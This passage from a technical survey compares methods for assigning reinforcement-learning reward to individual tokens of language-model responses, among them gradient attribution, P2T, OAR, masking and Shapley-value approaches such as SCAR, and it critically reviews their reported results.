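Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems, with five runs per method. On 500 held-out problems, CompPO reached 61.4% accuracy and GRPO 53.8%, and the worst CompPO run beat the best GRPO run. Other experiments separated the effects of the gate and the critic:

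| Gate | Critic | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.61 | Standard | 52.6% |
| From attention | Standard | 55.2% |
| Constant 0.61 | New | 56.4% |
| From attention, shuffled among tokens | New | 58.7% |
| Average for the token's position | New | 59.7% |
| From attention | New | 61.4% |

With the new critic, replacing the constant gate with the attention gate added 5 points. A schedule based only on a token's position in the response added 3.3 points, and shuffled gates added 2.3. Information specific to each response therefore added only 1.7 points beyond position alone. This difference was consistent across the five runs but much smaller than the overall lead over GRPO.

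CompPO's lead over GRPO also depends on GRPO's batch size. GRPO originally used only four responses to each of four prompts per update. In a single run with eight responses to each of eight prompts, its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 56.2%, and on a separate set of seven public tests it rose from 57.5% to 60.2%. CompPO scored 61.7% on those seven tests, so the larger batch closed most of the gap there. CompPO used the smaller batch, which makes its result more impressive but means that the two methods didn't have equal amounts of data.

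The gate multiplies the next state's value by at most about 0.80 at every step, so even with a perfect critic, a final reward of 1 would add less than 0.00002 to the value of a prefix 50 tokens earlier. Responses in this experiment could be up to 16,000 tokens long. In principle, almost all the credit from the checker should therefore go to the last few dozen tokens. The exact values for earlier tokens are practically zero, so any useful signal there must come from the critic's approximations. Shi and colleagues don't claim that the reward reaches earlier tokens undiminished or that their update is an unbiased gradient of the expected return. The experiments show that CompPO can work, but it is hard to see its success as evidence that attention finds the tokens responsible for the reward.

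### Attention or position?

If the reward model's attention tends to fall on the last few tokens, position is also a simpler explanation for some of ABC's behaviour. A fair test of attention should therefore compare it with a rule that uses position alone.

*AttnSR* (2026) uses attention to add rewards for individual steps while keeping the outcome reward. It is designed for agents, which take many actions before they learn whether they have succeeded. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, PPO scored 91.24% and AttnSR scored 97.08%. Step rewards that increased over time scored 92.34%, so position accounted for only a small part of the gain. This simpler rule also lacked AttnSR's adjustment for confidence, so attention alone may not explain the remaining gap of 4.7 points.

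## How are token rewards computed from gradients or by removing tokens?

One way to test how a token affects a network's output is to remove the token and score the response again. This test is more direct than using attention weights, which show how the network mixes information from its tokens but not how its output would change without a particular token.

A reward model reads each token as an embedding, a vector that represents that token. Let $E$ be the sequence of embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_N$ for a response of $N$ tokens. The removal score of token $i$ is

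$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}),$$

where $E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}$ is the same sequence with a null token, one that carries little meaning, in place of token $i$. The null token fills the gap so that all later tokens keep their positions.

Suppose a film review scores 2, but only 0.5 when a null token replaces "moving". The removal score of "moving" is the difference, 1.5. If removing a clumsy word raises the review's score, that word gets a negative removal score, whereas ABC would still reward it.

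Removal scores don't have to add up to the sequence score. If two words are both necessary for a reward of 1, removing either loses the whole reward, so their scores add up to 2. If two words duplicate each other, removing one may change nothing.

A removal score isn't an advantage either, because the test leaves all the later tokens as they were.

Scoring each token by removing it also requires another pass through the reward model, so scoring a group of eight 1,000-token responses to one prompt takes 8,000 extra passes.

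### The gradient estimate

A much cheaper method estimates all the removal scores at once from the reward model's derivatives:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing).$$

The gradient measures how quickly the score changes as the token's embedding moves slightly in each direction. Multiplying it by the distance from the null embedding gives the total change in score, assuming the rate stays constant over that distance. One forward pass computes the score and one backward pass computes the gradients for every token, so the number of passes no longer depends on the length of the response.

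The gradient estimate can be badly wrong when the slope of the score varies between the token and the null token. For example, a reward model might take a single number $e$ as input and give a score of $1-\exp(-e)$, which rises steeply at first and then levels off. If the token has $e=2$ and the null token has $e=0$, removing the token lowers the score by 0.865. But the slope at $e=2$ is only 0.135, so the gradient estimate is 0.135 × 2 = 0.27.

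This problem is called saturation. The token has already had nearly its full effect, so a small change to it makes little difference. Saturation can also rank tokens in the wrong order. A second token that added a steady 0.4 to the score would get a higher estimate than the first, although removing the second would lower the score by less than half as much.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which RUDDER considered as a way to split its predictions, repairs this by averaging the slope along the whole path from the null embedding to the actual one:

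$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i-e_\varnothing)^\top\int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i}R\big(E_\varnothing + a(E-E_\varnothing)\big)\,da.$$

Here $E_\varnothing$ is a sequence made up entirely of null tokens, and $a$ runs from 0 to 1. In the example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.432, and twice that is 0.865, which is exactly the removal score. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a few points:

| Where the slope is taken | Estimated contribution |
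|---|---|
| At the token itself, $e=2$ | 0.271 |
| Halfway, $e=1$ | 0.736 |
| Five evenly spaced points | 0.859 |
| Everywhere (exact integral) | 0.865 |

Each point requires its own forward and backward pass, so five points take five times as much compute as the plain gradient, but still far less than removing a thousand tokens one by one would.

Integrated gradients changes all the token embeddings together, so the contributions add up to the difference between the response's score and the score of a sequence of null tokens. This is useful for dividing a reward, but a token's contribution may differ from its removal score. If a score is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1, each input has a removal score of 1 but a contribution of only 0.5. The points along the path are also blends of two embeddings that correspond to no real text, and the reward model never learned to score them.

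All of these methods depend on the choice of null token. If it had $e=1$ instead of $e=0$ in the example, the removal score would fall from 0.865 to 0.233. No vocabulary entry is guaranteed to mean nothing, so the choice is partly trial and error.

### P2T

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use the gradient estimate to split the scores of a process reward model. Their method is called process-to-token attribution (P2T). In the version they revised in October 2026, it works as follows:

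1. The process reward model gives step $s$ of a solution a reward $R_s$, which is positive for a good step and negative for a bad one.
2. A backward pass estimates the influence $I_i$ of each token in that step. The null token is the padding token, a filler that almost never occurs inside a response.
3. Each token's weight is its share of the total influence in the step, ignoring signs: $w_i = |I_i|/\sum_j|I_j|$.
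4. The token's reward is $R_s + \eta\,w_i R_s$, with $\eta=0.5$.
5. P2T adds this reward to the response's ordinary GRPO advantage.

The process reward model receives the text only up to the end of the step. A token's reward therefore depends on the rest of its own step but not on later steps, so it should vary less than a token's reward under ABC.

Suppose a step of four tokens has a reward of 0.8. The last column shows a variant that also tested the sign of each token's influence:

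| Token | Estimated influence | Weight | P2T reward | Reward with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Second | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Every token receives at least the full step reward. Wu and colleagues keep this floor to limit the damage from errors in the noisy gradient estimates. As a result, the token rewards for a step of $n$ tokens add up to $(n+\eta)R_s$ (3.6 here) rather than the original reward. P2T is therefore not a reward redistribution in RUDDER's sense, and longer steps receive more reward in total.

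Ignoring signs gives the second token a larger reward than the third and fourth, even though it lowered the step's score and they raised it. If the step's reward were −0.8, the first token would also get the largest penalty, even though the step would have scored worse without it.

Step 5 can also reverse the direction of an update. In the earlier GRPO example, each token of a wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. Adding a P2T reward of 1.04 to a token from a good step would raise its advantage to 0.46, so training would reinforce that token even though the final answer was wrong.

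### P2T's results

Wu and colleagues trained several models with GRPO alone and with GRPO plus P2T. The average accuracies on seven mathematics tests were:

| Model | Before RL | GRPO | GRPO with P2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 48.0 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 19.8 | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.8 | 50.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking | 63.3 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
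| Qwen3-1.7B, without thinking | 40.0 | 47.8 | 53.0 |

P2T did better on every test with every model. The largest gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 28.8% to 40.3%. P2T also raised the average score of a model that reads images and text from 54.9 to 57.5. On a mix of math and programming tests, it averaged 40.7, compared with 36.0 for PRIME and 33.5 for GRPO.

These are large gains, but GRPO learned only from whether the final answer was correct, while P2T also had a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. To separate the effect of that model from the effect of splitting rewards among tokens, the team gave every token its step's reward without splitting it. This raised the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 2.6 points, from 48.0 to 50.6. Splitting the reward among tokens added another 3.2 points, bringing the average to 53.8.

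The quality of the process reward model mattered about as much as the token-level split. Full P2T averaged 52.4 and 50.0 with two other process reward models, and 50.0 is slightly below the score with the best process reward model and no token-level split.

It is also surprising that the split could matter so much. The bonuses in a step add up to only half of the step reward, so in a step of 100 tokens the average bonus is 0.5% of the reward that every token already gets. Even a token with a fifth of the influence gets only 10% extra. Varying $\eta$ between 0.25 and 1 changed the average score by at most 0.6 points. The ablations don't include random weights, which would show whether the bonuses have to go to the right tokens.

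### The null token, signs and exact removal

The choice of null token made a large difference:

| Null token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8 |
| Average of all embeddings in the vocabulary | 52.5 |
| Vector of zeros | 51.4 |
| Marker that ends a turn | 50.3 |

The end-of-turn marker removed the whole benefit of the split. Wu and colleagues suggest that it adds information instead of taking it away, because it signals that the response is complete, which matters to a model that evaluates solutions. The zero vector and the average embedding don't signal this, but the reward model never saw them during training.

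Using the signs of the influences, as in the last column of the earlier table, lowered the average from 53.8 to 52.6. The team thinks this may be because positive and negative influences don't balance within a step.

These ablations are hard to interpret because the method differs between two versions of the paper, but the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on individual tests are identical. In the version that Wu and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, the weights come from a softmax of the signed influences. A softmax turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for larger numbers. For Qwen2.5 models, that version also gives the token reward a tenth as much weight in the advantage as the other version does.

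The conference version also reports 52.6 and 53.8, but as a comparison of the plain gradient with integrated gradients, whereas the October version uses them to compare signed weights with absolute ones. It is therefore unclear which rule produced the main results and whether integrated gradients helped.

Neither version compares the gradient estimate with exact removal. We don't know how often saturation distorts P2T's rewards, or whether more accurate removal scores would improve training.

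### Comparing a token with its alternatives

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* reports a test of P2T by another team, which trained Qwen3-14B to follow general instructions using a reward model for whole responses. On AlpacaEval, the model trained with P2T won 36.4% of comparisons, and the one trained with GRPO won 37.4%. On the harder Arena-Hard test, the P2T model won 29.7% and the GRPO model won 28.5%.

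P2T therefore brought no clear benefit there. This would make sense if most of its gain in mathematics came from process rewards. However, the test covers only one model on a different kind of task, and the team that ran it was promoting a rival method.

That method, DATC, also uses the reward model's gradient but replaces the null token with the policy's own alternatives. If $p_t(c)$ is the probability that the policy gave to token $c$ at position $t$, the estimated benefit of choosing token $b$ there is

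$$C_t(b)=\nabla_{e_t}R^\top\Big(e_b-\sum_c p_t(c)\,e_c\Big).$$

The sum is the average embedding of the tokens the policy might have written at that point, which makes the estimate more like an advantage. If the policy was almost certain to write a token, such as the second half of a long word, the average nearly equals that token's embedding and the estimated benefit is close to zero, even though removing the token could lower the score a lot. The estimate is still linear, and it holds the rest of the response fixed.

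DATC combines these estimates to predict how much each token's GRPO update would raise the reward-model score, and gives more weight to updates with larger predicted gains. The weights average 1 in each response. On AlpacaEval, DATC won 49.6% of comparisons. Shuffling the weights among the tokens reduced this to 32.6%, so the gain depended on which tokens got the large weights. The gain was much smaller when training started from the instruction-tuned version of the same model, where DATC won 73.7% and GRPO won 72.8%.

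### Gradients from a judge

The same gradient methods work with a language model that acts as a judge. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting policy to judge, true or false, whether a response meets each criterion on a list. For each criterion that the response meets, the method takes the gradient of that verdict's log-probability and multiplies it by each token's embedding, which amounts to using a vector of zeros as the null token. A softmax then converts the results into each token's share of the reward for that criterion.

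Saturation could be a particular problem. When the judge is almost certain of its verdict, the log-probability is close to its maximum of zero and changes very little, so the gradients shrink. The softmax then divides the reward almost evenly among the tokens, unless it is very sharp.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, *Grad2Reward* raised the score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, from 39.5 with GRPO to 44.5. On three other tests of medical and scientific answers, the gains were 1.9 to 2.8 points. Zhang and colleagues also tried two weightings based only on the size of each token's gradient. These scored 38.0 and 38.7 on HealthBench, slightly below GRPO. They appear better than GRPO in the paper's ablation table because the row labelled GRPO repeats the untrained model's scores.

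Besides changing how the reward is split, the method credits each token with its reward-to-go and subtracts an average over all positions, so the last tokens of even a good response can get a negative advantage. An even split of the reward would have the same effect, so it would have been a useful control.

### Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping

An answer checker has no gradient, and removing tokens from the reasoning doesn't change its score if the written answer stays the same. Two methods instead measure how strongly each part of the reasoning affects the model's own prediction of the answer.

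Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, call their method OAR. Its perturbation form, OAR-P, replaces one token at a time with the padding token and compares the model's probabilities for the final answer before and after:

$$I_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P\,\|\,P^{(t)}\big).$$

$P$ is the original distribution, $P^{(t)}$ is the distribution with token $t$ masked, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

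Masking a token with score $I_t$ can change the probability of any set of outcomes, including the correct ones, by at most $\sqrt{I_t/2}$. A score of 0.02, for example, limits the change to 10 percentage points. A large score doesn't necessarily mean that the token affects the reward, because masking it may only move probability from one wrong answer to another.

The gradient form, OAR-G, adds a little random noise to all the embeddings and measures the divergence between the clean and the noisy answer distributions. It then multiplies the gradient of that divergence by each token's embedding and takes the absolute value. Without the noise, the divergence would be at its minimum of zero, so its gradient would also be zero. One backward pass is enough to score all tokens, but each score depends partly on the random noise.

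Both forms rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 within each response. If $\hat I_t$ is the rescaled score and $\tau$ is a threshold, the weight is

$$\omega_t=\begin{cases}\hat I_t/\tau & \text{if } \hat I_t<\tau,\\[2pt] 1+\beta\,\dfrac{\hat I_t-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } \hat I_t\ge\tau.\end{cases}$$

With $\tau=0.4$ and $\beta=2$, the settings in the main experiments, scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 1 get weights of 0.5, 2 and 3. A final rescaling makes the weights average 1, so the response keeps its total GRPO credit. As with FlowTracer, the tokens that most influenced a wrong answer receive the largest penalties.

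Li and colleagues compared both forms with random weights and with weights based on the entropy at each token. The average scores on mathematics tests were:

| Token weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Entropy | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

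Random weights didn't help, so unequal weights alone don't explain the gain. OAR-G achieved between 74% and 86% of OAR-P's improvement over GRPO, while entropy, which doesn't depend on the answer, achieved between 27% and 58%. Comparing OAR-G with OAR-P is the closest available substitute for the comparison missing from the P2T paper. The result suggests that a gradient can replace removal well in training, at least with these small noise-based gradients.

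The differences are only a few points. On single attempts at AIME 2024, for example, OAR-P raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 13.5% to 15.2%. The table doesn't show how much results vary between runs, and for the two larger models, the averages mix accuracy on a single attempt with the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts.

The rule that turns scores into weights mattered more than the choice between removal and gradients. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, GRPO scored 75.8, while OAR-G scored 78.1 with a threshold of 0.3 and 74.2 with a threshold of 0.7. With a threshold of 0, which boosts tokens without suppressing any, training became unstable and the score fell to 61.3.

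OAR-G made the update phase of training 1.4 times as long as GRPO's. OAR-P made the phase 4.2 times as long when the masked sequences ran in parallel, and 18.7 times as long when they ran one after another. Responses in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens, so exact removal would require much more computation for long reasoning traces.

### Masking whole calculations

Masking a whole phrase or calculation at a time needs far fewer passes than masking one token at a time. In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) use text patterns to find up to ten spans in a solution, such as equations, intermediate calculations and sentences. They measure each span's importance by how far the log-probability of the model's final answer falls when they replace the span with padding tokens.

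The method rescales the importance scores within each response and converts them into weights from 0.5 to 4. Tokens outside the spans keep a weight of 1, and answer tokens get 1.5. It then multiplies each token's usual advantage by its weight. Unlike OAR, it doesn't force the weights to average 1, so it can change the total credit of a response.

Khandoga and colleagues trained three small models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on grade-school mathematics problems. They included two controls. One drew random weights from the same range, and the other inverted the scores so that the least important spans got the largest weights. Average accuracies over three runs were:

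| Model | Masking | Uniform | Random | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

The gains over uniform credit were 0.8 to 1.1 points, or about 10 to 14 extra correct answers on a test of 1,319 problems. Only the gain for Qwen2.5-3B was statistically significant at the end of training. But masking beat inverted weights by 1.4 to 2.5 points, so the order of the scores seems to contain useful information.

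Some of that information may just be how long a span is and whether it contains equations. Longer spans tended to get higher scores, with a correlation of 0.56, and sequences of equations were 11 times as common among the most important spans as among the least important ones. The team didn't test a rule that just gives more weight to long calculations. The random control doesn't settle this, because it drew a separate weight for every token, so tokens in the same span no longer shared a weight.

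One of the paper's examples shows the appeal and limits of masking. The problem asks how many of 36 dishes someone who avoids mango can eat. The step that calculates a sixth of 36 gets the highest score, 806, and the total number of mango dishes gets 646. These seem like the right steps to reward. But an introductory phrase about breaking down the problem gets 387, more than any of the remaining lines. The final subtraction, which produces the answer 28, gets the lowest score, 102. The next line repeats the 28, so the model can still get the answer from there when the subtraction is masked. The scores are also far too large to be changes in the log-probability of a two-digit number, so the paper must use a different scale or a longer answer span than its formula suggests.

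Masking made training 32% to 74% slower, but the models matched the final accuracy of models trained with uniform credit after only 100 to 225 of the 500 steps, which can make up for the extra time.

On a programming test, masking brought no consistent benefit. Its best result was 53.7%, compared with 54.2% for uniform credit. Khandoga and colleagues point out that their patterns match arithmetic but not loops, conditions or function calls. They also suggest that a program works only if many parts are right at once, so no single span affects the result as much as a key calculation affects a numerical answer.

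## What do Shapley values change, and what do they cost?

Suppose a reward model scores a letter 1 if it contains an apology and 0 if it doesn't. One letter opens with "I am sorry" and closes with "Please accept my apologies". Removing either phrase alone leaves the score at 1, so each phrase has a removal score of 0, even though removing both would lower the letter's score to 0.

We compute Shapley values by removing both phrases and adding them back one at a time, in each of the two possible orders. The phrase added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each phrase comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets an average credit of 0.5.

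### The formula and its axioms

Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for games in which several players produce something together and have to divide it. Let $v(S)$ be the amount that a group of players $S$ produces without the others. With $n$ players in total, the share of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the value player $i$ adds by joining $S$. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the players in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

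This is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the whole group minus the value of the empty group.
- Symmetry: two players who always add the same amount get the same share.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the value is the sum of two other values, each player's share is the sum of the shares in those two games.

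Efficiency is the axiom that preserves the total reward.

Removal scores and prefix differences use the same bracket with only one choice of $S$. A removal score always adds the unit last, and a prefix difference adds units in the order the model wrote them. For the two apologies, and for a second case where the score is 1 only if both phrases are present, the results are:

| Case | Removal scores | Prefix differences | Shapley values |
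|---|---|---|---|
| Either phrase is enough | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both phrases are necessary | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The Shapley values add up to the right total in both rows, but they don't distinguish a redundant phrase from an essential one. They also differ from advantages. Once the letter contains an apology, a second one can't raise the score, so its advantage is zero, but its Shapley value is 0.5.

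### SCAR

In SCAR, Cao and colleagues apply the rule to reward models. The players are pieces of the response, and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score when only the pieces in $S$ are present. Empty spaces replace the missing pieces, and the others stay in their original order. Each piece's Shapley value becomes a reward at its last token. In two of the three experiments, 20% of the original score also stayed at the end of the response.

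Unlike ABC, SCAR can give negative rewards. In one example, a film review with a score of 10 calls scenes "disturbing to sit through" but the story "powerful and moving". "Moving" receives 4.0 and "powerful" 2.2, while several words in "disturbing to sit through" receive negative rewards.

The reward model's arbitrary zero point still has a small effect. SCAR sets the value of an empty response to zero, so adding a constant $c$ to all other scores raises the reward of each of the $n$ pieces by $c/n$. This can turn a small penalty into a reward, but it doesn't change the differences between the pieces' rewards.

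### Reducing the cost

The exact formula needs a score for every subset of pieces. A summary of 53 tokens, the length in SCAR's experiment, has about nine quadrillion subsets. SCAR therefore uses tokens as pieces only for very short texts. For longer texts, it uses whole sentences or grammatical phrases that a parser identifies.

SCAR also replaces Shapley values with Owen values, which group the players and consider only orders that keep each group together. To find a phrase's share, it tries different combinations within that phrase's group but adds or removes every other group as a block. With twelve phrases in four groups of three, this reduces the number of subsets from 4,096 to 208. SCAR nests smaller groups inside larger ones, so the number of scores grows with the square of the number of pieces instead of exponentially.

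The shares still add up to the same total, but they now depend on the grouping. If a letter contained three interchangeable apologies, each would have a Shapley value of one third. If two of them were in the same group, each of those two would have an Owen value of one quarter, and the third would have one half. So the way a parser divides a sentence can change the credit its words receive.

Even with Owen values, token-level SCAR took 48 GPU-hours to train a 1-billion-parameter model on summaries for 1,000 steps. Phrase-level SCAR took 7 GPU-hours and reached a similar reward. For the same computing time, token-level SCAR reached a lower reward than ABC, while phrase-level SCAR reached a higher reward than all the rival methods. These comparisons use a single run of each method.

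### SCAR's results

Cao and colleagues tested SCAR in the same experiments in which they tested ABC, with the same PPO settings for every method. The average scores on test prompts were:

| Task | Plain PPO | Even spreading | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

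SCAR scored higher than every other method, including ABC, on all three tasks. The gain over plain PPO can't come just from giving some of the reward earlier, because spreading the score evenly barely helped with summaries and did harm in dialogue. Where SCAR placed the reward seems to have mattered. The team didn't try shuffling the Shapley values among the pieces, which would have tested this more directly. Some of the reported variation is surprisingly small for five separate reinforcement-learning runs.

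Language model judges preferred SCAR's summaries to plain PPO's in 61.2% of comparisons and its dialogue responses in 56.3%. Both leads are modest, but with about 1,000 comparisons per task, they are unlikely to be due to chance. On film reviews, SCAR also scored higher than plain PPO at the same distance from the starting model, so its gains didn't come only from moving further.

### Learning how to mix attributions

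A second test of Shapley values on dialogue was less favourable. Koo, Yang and colleagues (*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, 2025) used the same kind of policy and reward model as SCAR's dialogue experiment. They computed approximate Shapley values with the program SHAP, and a second set of token scores with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the reward model's outputs on partly masked text. They then used a softmax to turn each set into positive shares of the sequence score.

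The team then searched for the best way to mix these shares with each other, with attention weights and with the original reward. Bayesian optimisation chose the weights. It tries one mixture, trains the policy briefly, measures the reward on validation prompts, and uses the results so far to choose the next mixture to try. The team ran 25 such trials. The final results on the dialogue task were:

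| Reward | Reward-model score | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Original score at the end | 5.94 | 48.7% |
| SHAP, fixed weight | 5.91 | 54.0% |
| Attention, fixed weight | 6.24 | 51.4% |
| SHAP, learned weight | 5.99 | 55.8% |
| SHAP and LIME, learned weights | 6.58 | 56.3% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, learned weights | 5.74 | 51.0% |

SHAP alone didn't raise the reward-model score, though GPT-4 preferred its answers more often. The softmax may have hurt SHAP by making every share positive, as they are in ABC. When a response has a negative score, the most harmful token then gets the smallest penalty.

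The mixture of SHAP and LIME did best, but adding attention made it worse. A successful search could have avoided this by giving attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that 25 trials don't guarantee convergence. The search picks mixtures that raise the reward, which is useful for training but doesn't show that they credit the right tokens.

### Scoring text with holes

SCAR makes the demanding assumption that a reward model gives meaningful scores to text with pieces missing, and Cao and colleagues list this as a limitation. In a response of 20 pieces, only 5% of each piece's Shapley value comes from comparing the complete response with a version that lacks that piece. The other 95% comes from comparing two incomplete texts, and on average about half of the other pieces are missing.

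Zhang, SCAR's co-author, criticises earlier methods because they score partial sequences that are unlike the reward model's training data, but SCAR does this too. Most of its inputs have gaps in the middle, whereas a prefix is at least the natural beginning of a text. Nikulkov found that standard reward models already do poorly on half-finished responses, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better on text with gaps.

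Missing tokens can also reverse a sentence's meaning. If "not" is missing from the warning "You should not mix bleach with ammonia", adding "bleach" completes dangerous advice, and the score should fall. "Bleach" comes before "not" in half of the orders in which tokens can be added, so it could get a negative reward even though the full warning is good.

Efficiency hides such errors, just as telescoping does in RED. Suppose the reward model gives the letter 1 when only the opening apology is present, but mistakenly gives it 0.2 when only the closing apology is present. The Shapley values become 0.9 and 0.1, which still add up to 1.

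SCAR's results show that the scores contain some useful information despite the gaps in the text. A sentiment classifier, for example, can probably recognise "moving" as positive even in a broken sentence. A reward model may struggle more to judge a long argument with half its steps missing.

### Choosing players that can stand alone

One solution is to use a reward that can score fragments. Nath, Garakani and colleagues (2026), in *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization*, note that standard preference reward models don't meet SCAR's requirement. They train language models to write product searches and take the reward from a retrieval system, which accepts even a single phrase as a query. In one example, adding "coats" to two other phrases raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.72. On a fashion search task, the method reached a ranking score of 85% in about 400 training steps, while GRPO needed more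 than 800 to get close.

The method considers only groups of adjacent phrases so that its running time grows only in proportion to the number of phrases. This restriction changes how the reward is divided. If a search succeeds only when all three of its phrases are present, the middle phrase gets zero, because the formula never compares the full search with one missing only the middle phrase. The shares also may not add up to the reward, so Nath and colleagues rescale them to keep the average token advantage equal to GRPO's.

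Shapley values are easier to use when the players are complete answers. *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a model that offers several suggestions at once and receives the rating of the best one. If three suggestions have ratings of 5, 4 and 3, their Shapley values are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. The reward model rates each suggestion separately, so it never has to score text with holes in it, and the exact values need only a little arithmetic. If several suggestions are equally correct and the rest are worthless, the correct ones share the reward equally, as the two apologies did. The method improved on GRPO in summarisation, code suggestion and film recommendation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) divides credit among the agents in a multi-agent system. Neither method needs to find the important tokens within an answer.

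### Resampling the missing parts

Cao and colleagues describe a better definition of $v(S)$ that they don't use, which is the average score when the pieces in $S$ are kept and the current policy writes the rest. The reward model would then score only complete responses, and the values would depend on what else the policy might have written, as credit assignment requires. If $S$ is a prefix, this $v(S)$ is the prefix's value.

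This is difficult because $S$ can also contain later pieces without the earlier ones. A language model writes from left to right, so it can't easily produce an opening that fits an existing ending. Each subset would also need several new samples, in addition to the reward model's calculations.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies a version of this idea to reinforcement learning in general. The players are the actions in an episode. To measure the contribution of a set of actions, the method replays the episode and replaces those actions with samples from a baseline policy. The drop in return is the set's value, and the Shapley formula divides the total among the individual actions. The baseline can be random behaviour, an older policy or the current policy, which the team used in its training experiments.

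If a replacement leads to a new state, the method samples new actions from there, and it reuses an original action only if the replay returns to the state in which the policy chose it. In text, changing one token changes every later prefix, so the replay never returns to the original response. When the current policy is also the baseline, each replay amounts to keeping a prefix and writing a new continuation. This leaves no holes in the text, but it is close to what Kazemnejad and colleagues already do to estimate advantages without Shapley values.

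### The gradient-equivalence lemma

The credits $\phi_t$ add up to $R-R'$, where $R$ is the observed return and $R'$ is the return after replacing every action. Li and colleagues state that the credits give the same expected policy gradient as the original return:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \phi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

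The lemma assumes that the environment's random events are independent from step to step. It also requires that, given the state, $R'$ contains no information about the action the policy originally chose. Drawing all the replacement actions afresh is meant to ensure this second condition. $R'$ then acts like a baseline and cancels out of the expected gradient.

This argument works if every action receives the sum of all the credits. But the left-hand side of the lemma gives each action only its own credit, and the proof doesn't establish that version. The apology example shows that it can fail. Suppose the policy includes an apology in the opening with probability ½, and independently includes one in the closing with probability ½. The expected score is 0.75. If the opening has no apology, the method gives these values:

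| Closing | Score | Credit for opening | Credit for closing | Exact advantage of closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 1 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| No apology | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.5 |

The credit for the closing is in the right direction but a quarter too small. The missing part goes to the opening, whose credit changes with a choice the policy made later. Adding the two credits removes the error, because the totals of 0.25 and −0.75 differ by 1, as the scores do. But it also brings back some of the noise that separate credits were meant to remove.

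The gradient must also treat the baseline policy as fixed. If the baseline always equals the current policy, $R$ and $R'$ have the same average, so the expected total credit is zero for every policy and there is nothing to maximise.

### Results on small tasks

Li and colleagues combined these credits with PPO and compared the result with PPO alone, REINFORCE (the plain policy gradient) and eight earlier credit-assignment methods, including RUDDER. In one task, the first of 100 actions determines whether the reward depends on the last action or on a coin toss. The new method outperformed all the others when moderate noise was added to the rewards, but several matched or beat it without added noise.

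In a simpler test, only the first of 100 actions affected a very noisy final reward. The method found the best policy in all runs, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO. It needed two simulated steps for every step of a normal episode, but used about half as many steps in total as PPO because it learned from far fewer episodes.

A third task requires a long chain of correct actions but gives a small reward for giving up at each step. Every run started with one successful episode in memory. The rival methods had all failed by a chain length of 15. The new method kept learning on longer chains, though less reliably on the longest ones. It succeeded only when it also replayed the episodes with the largest credits more often. With 16 replays per episode, it learned from fewer episodes but didn't save simulation steps overall.

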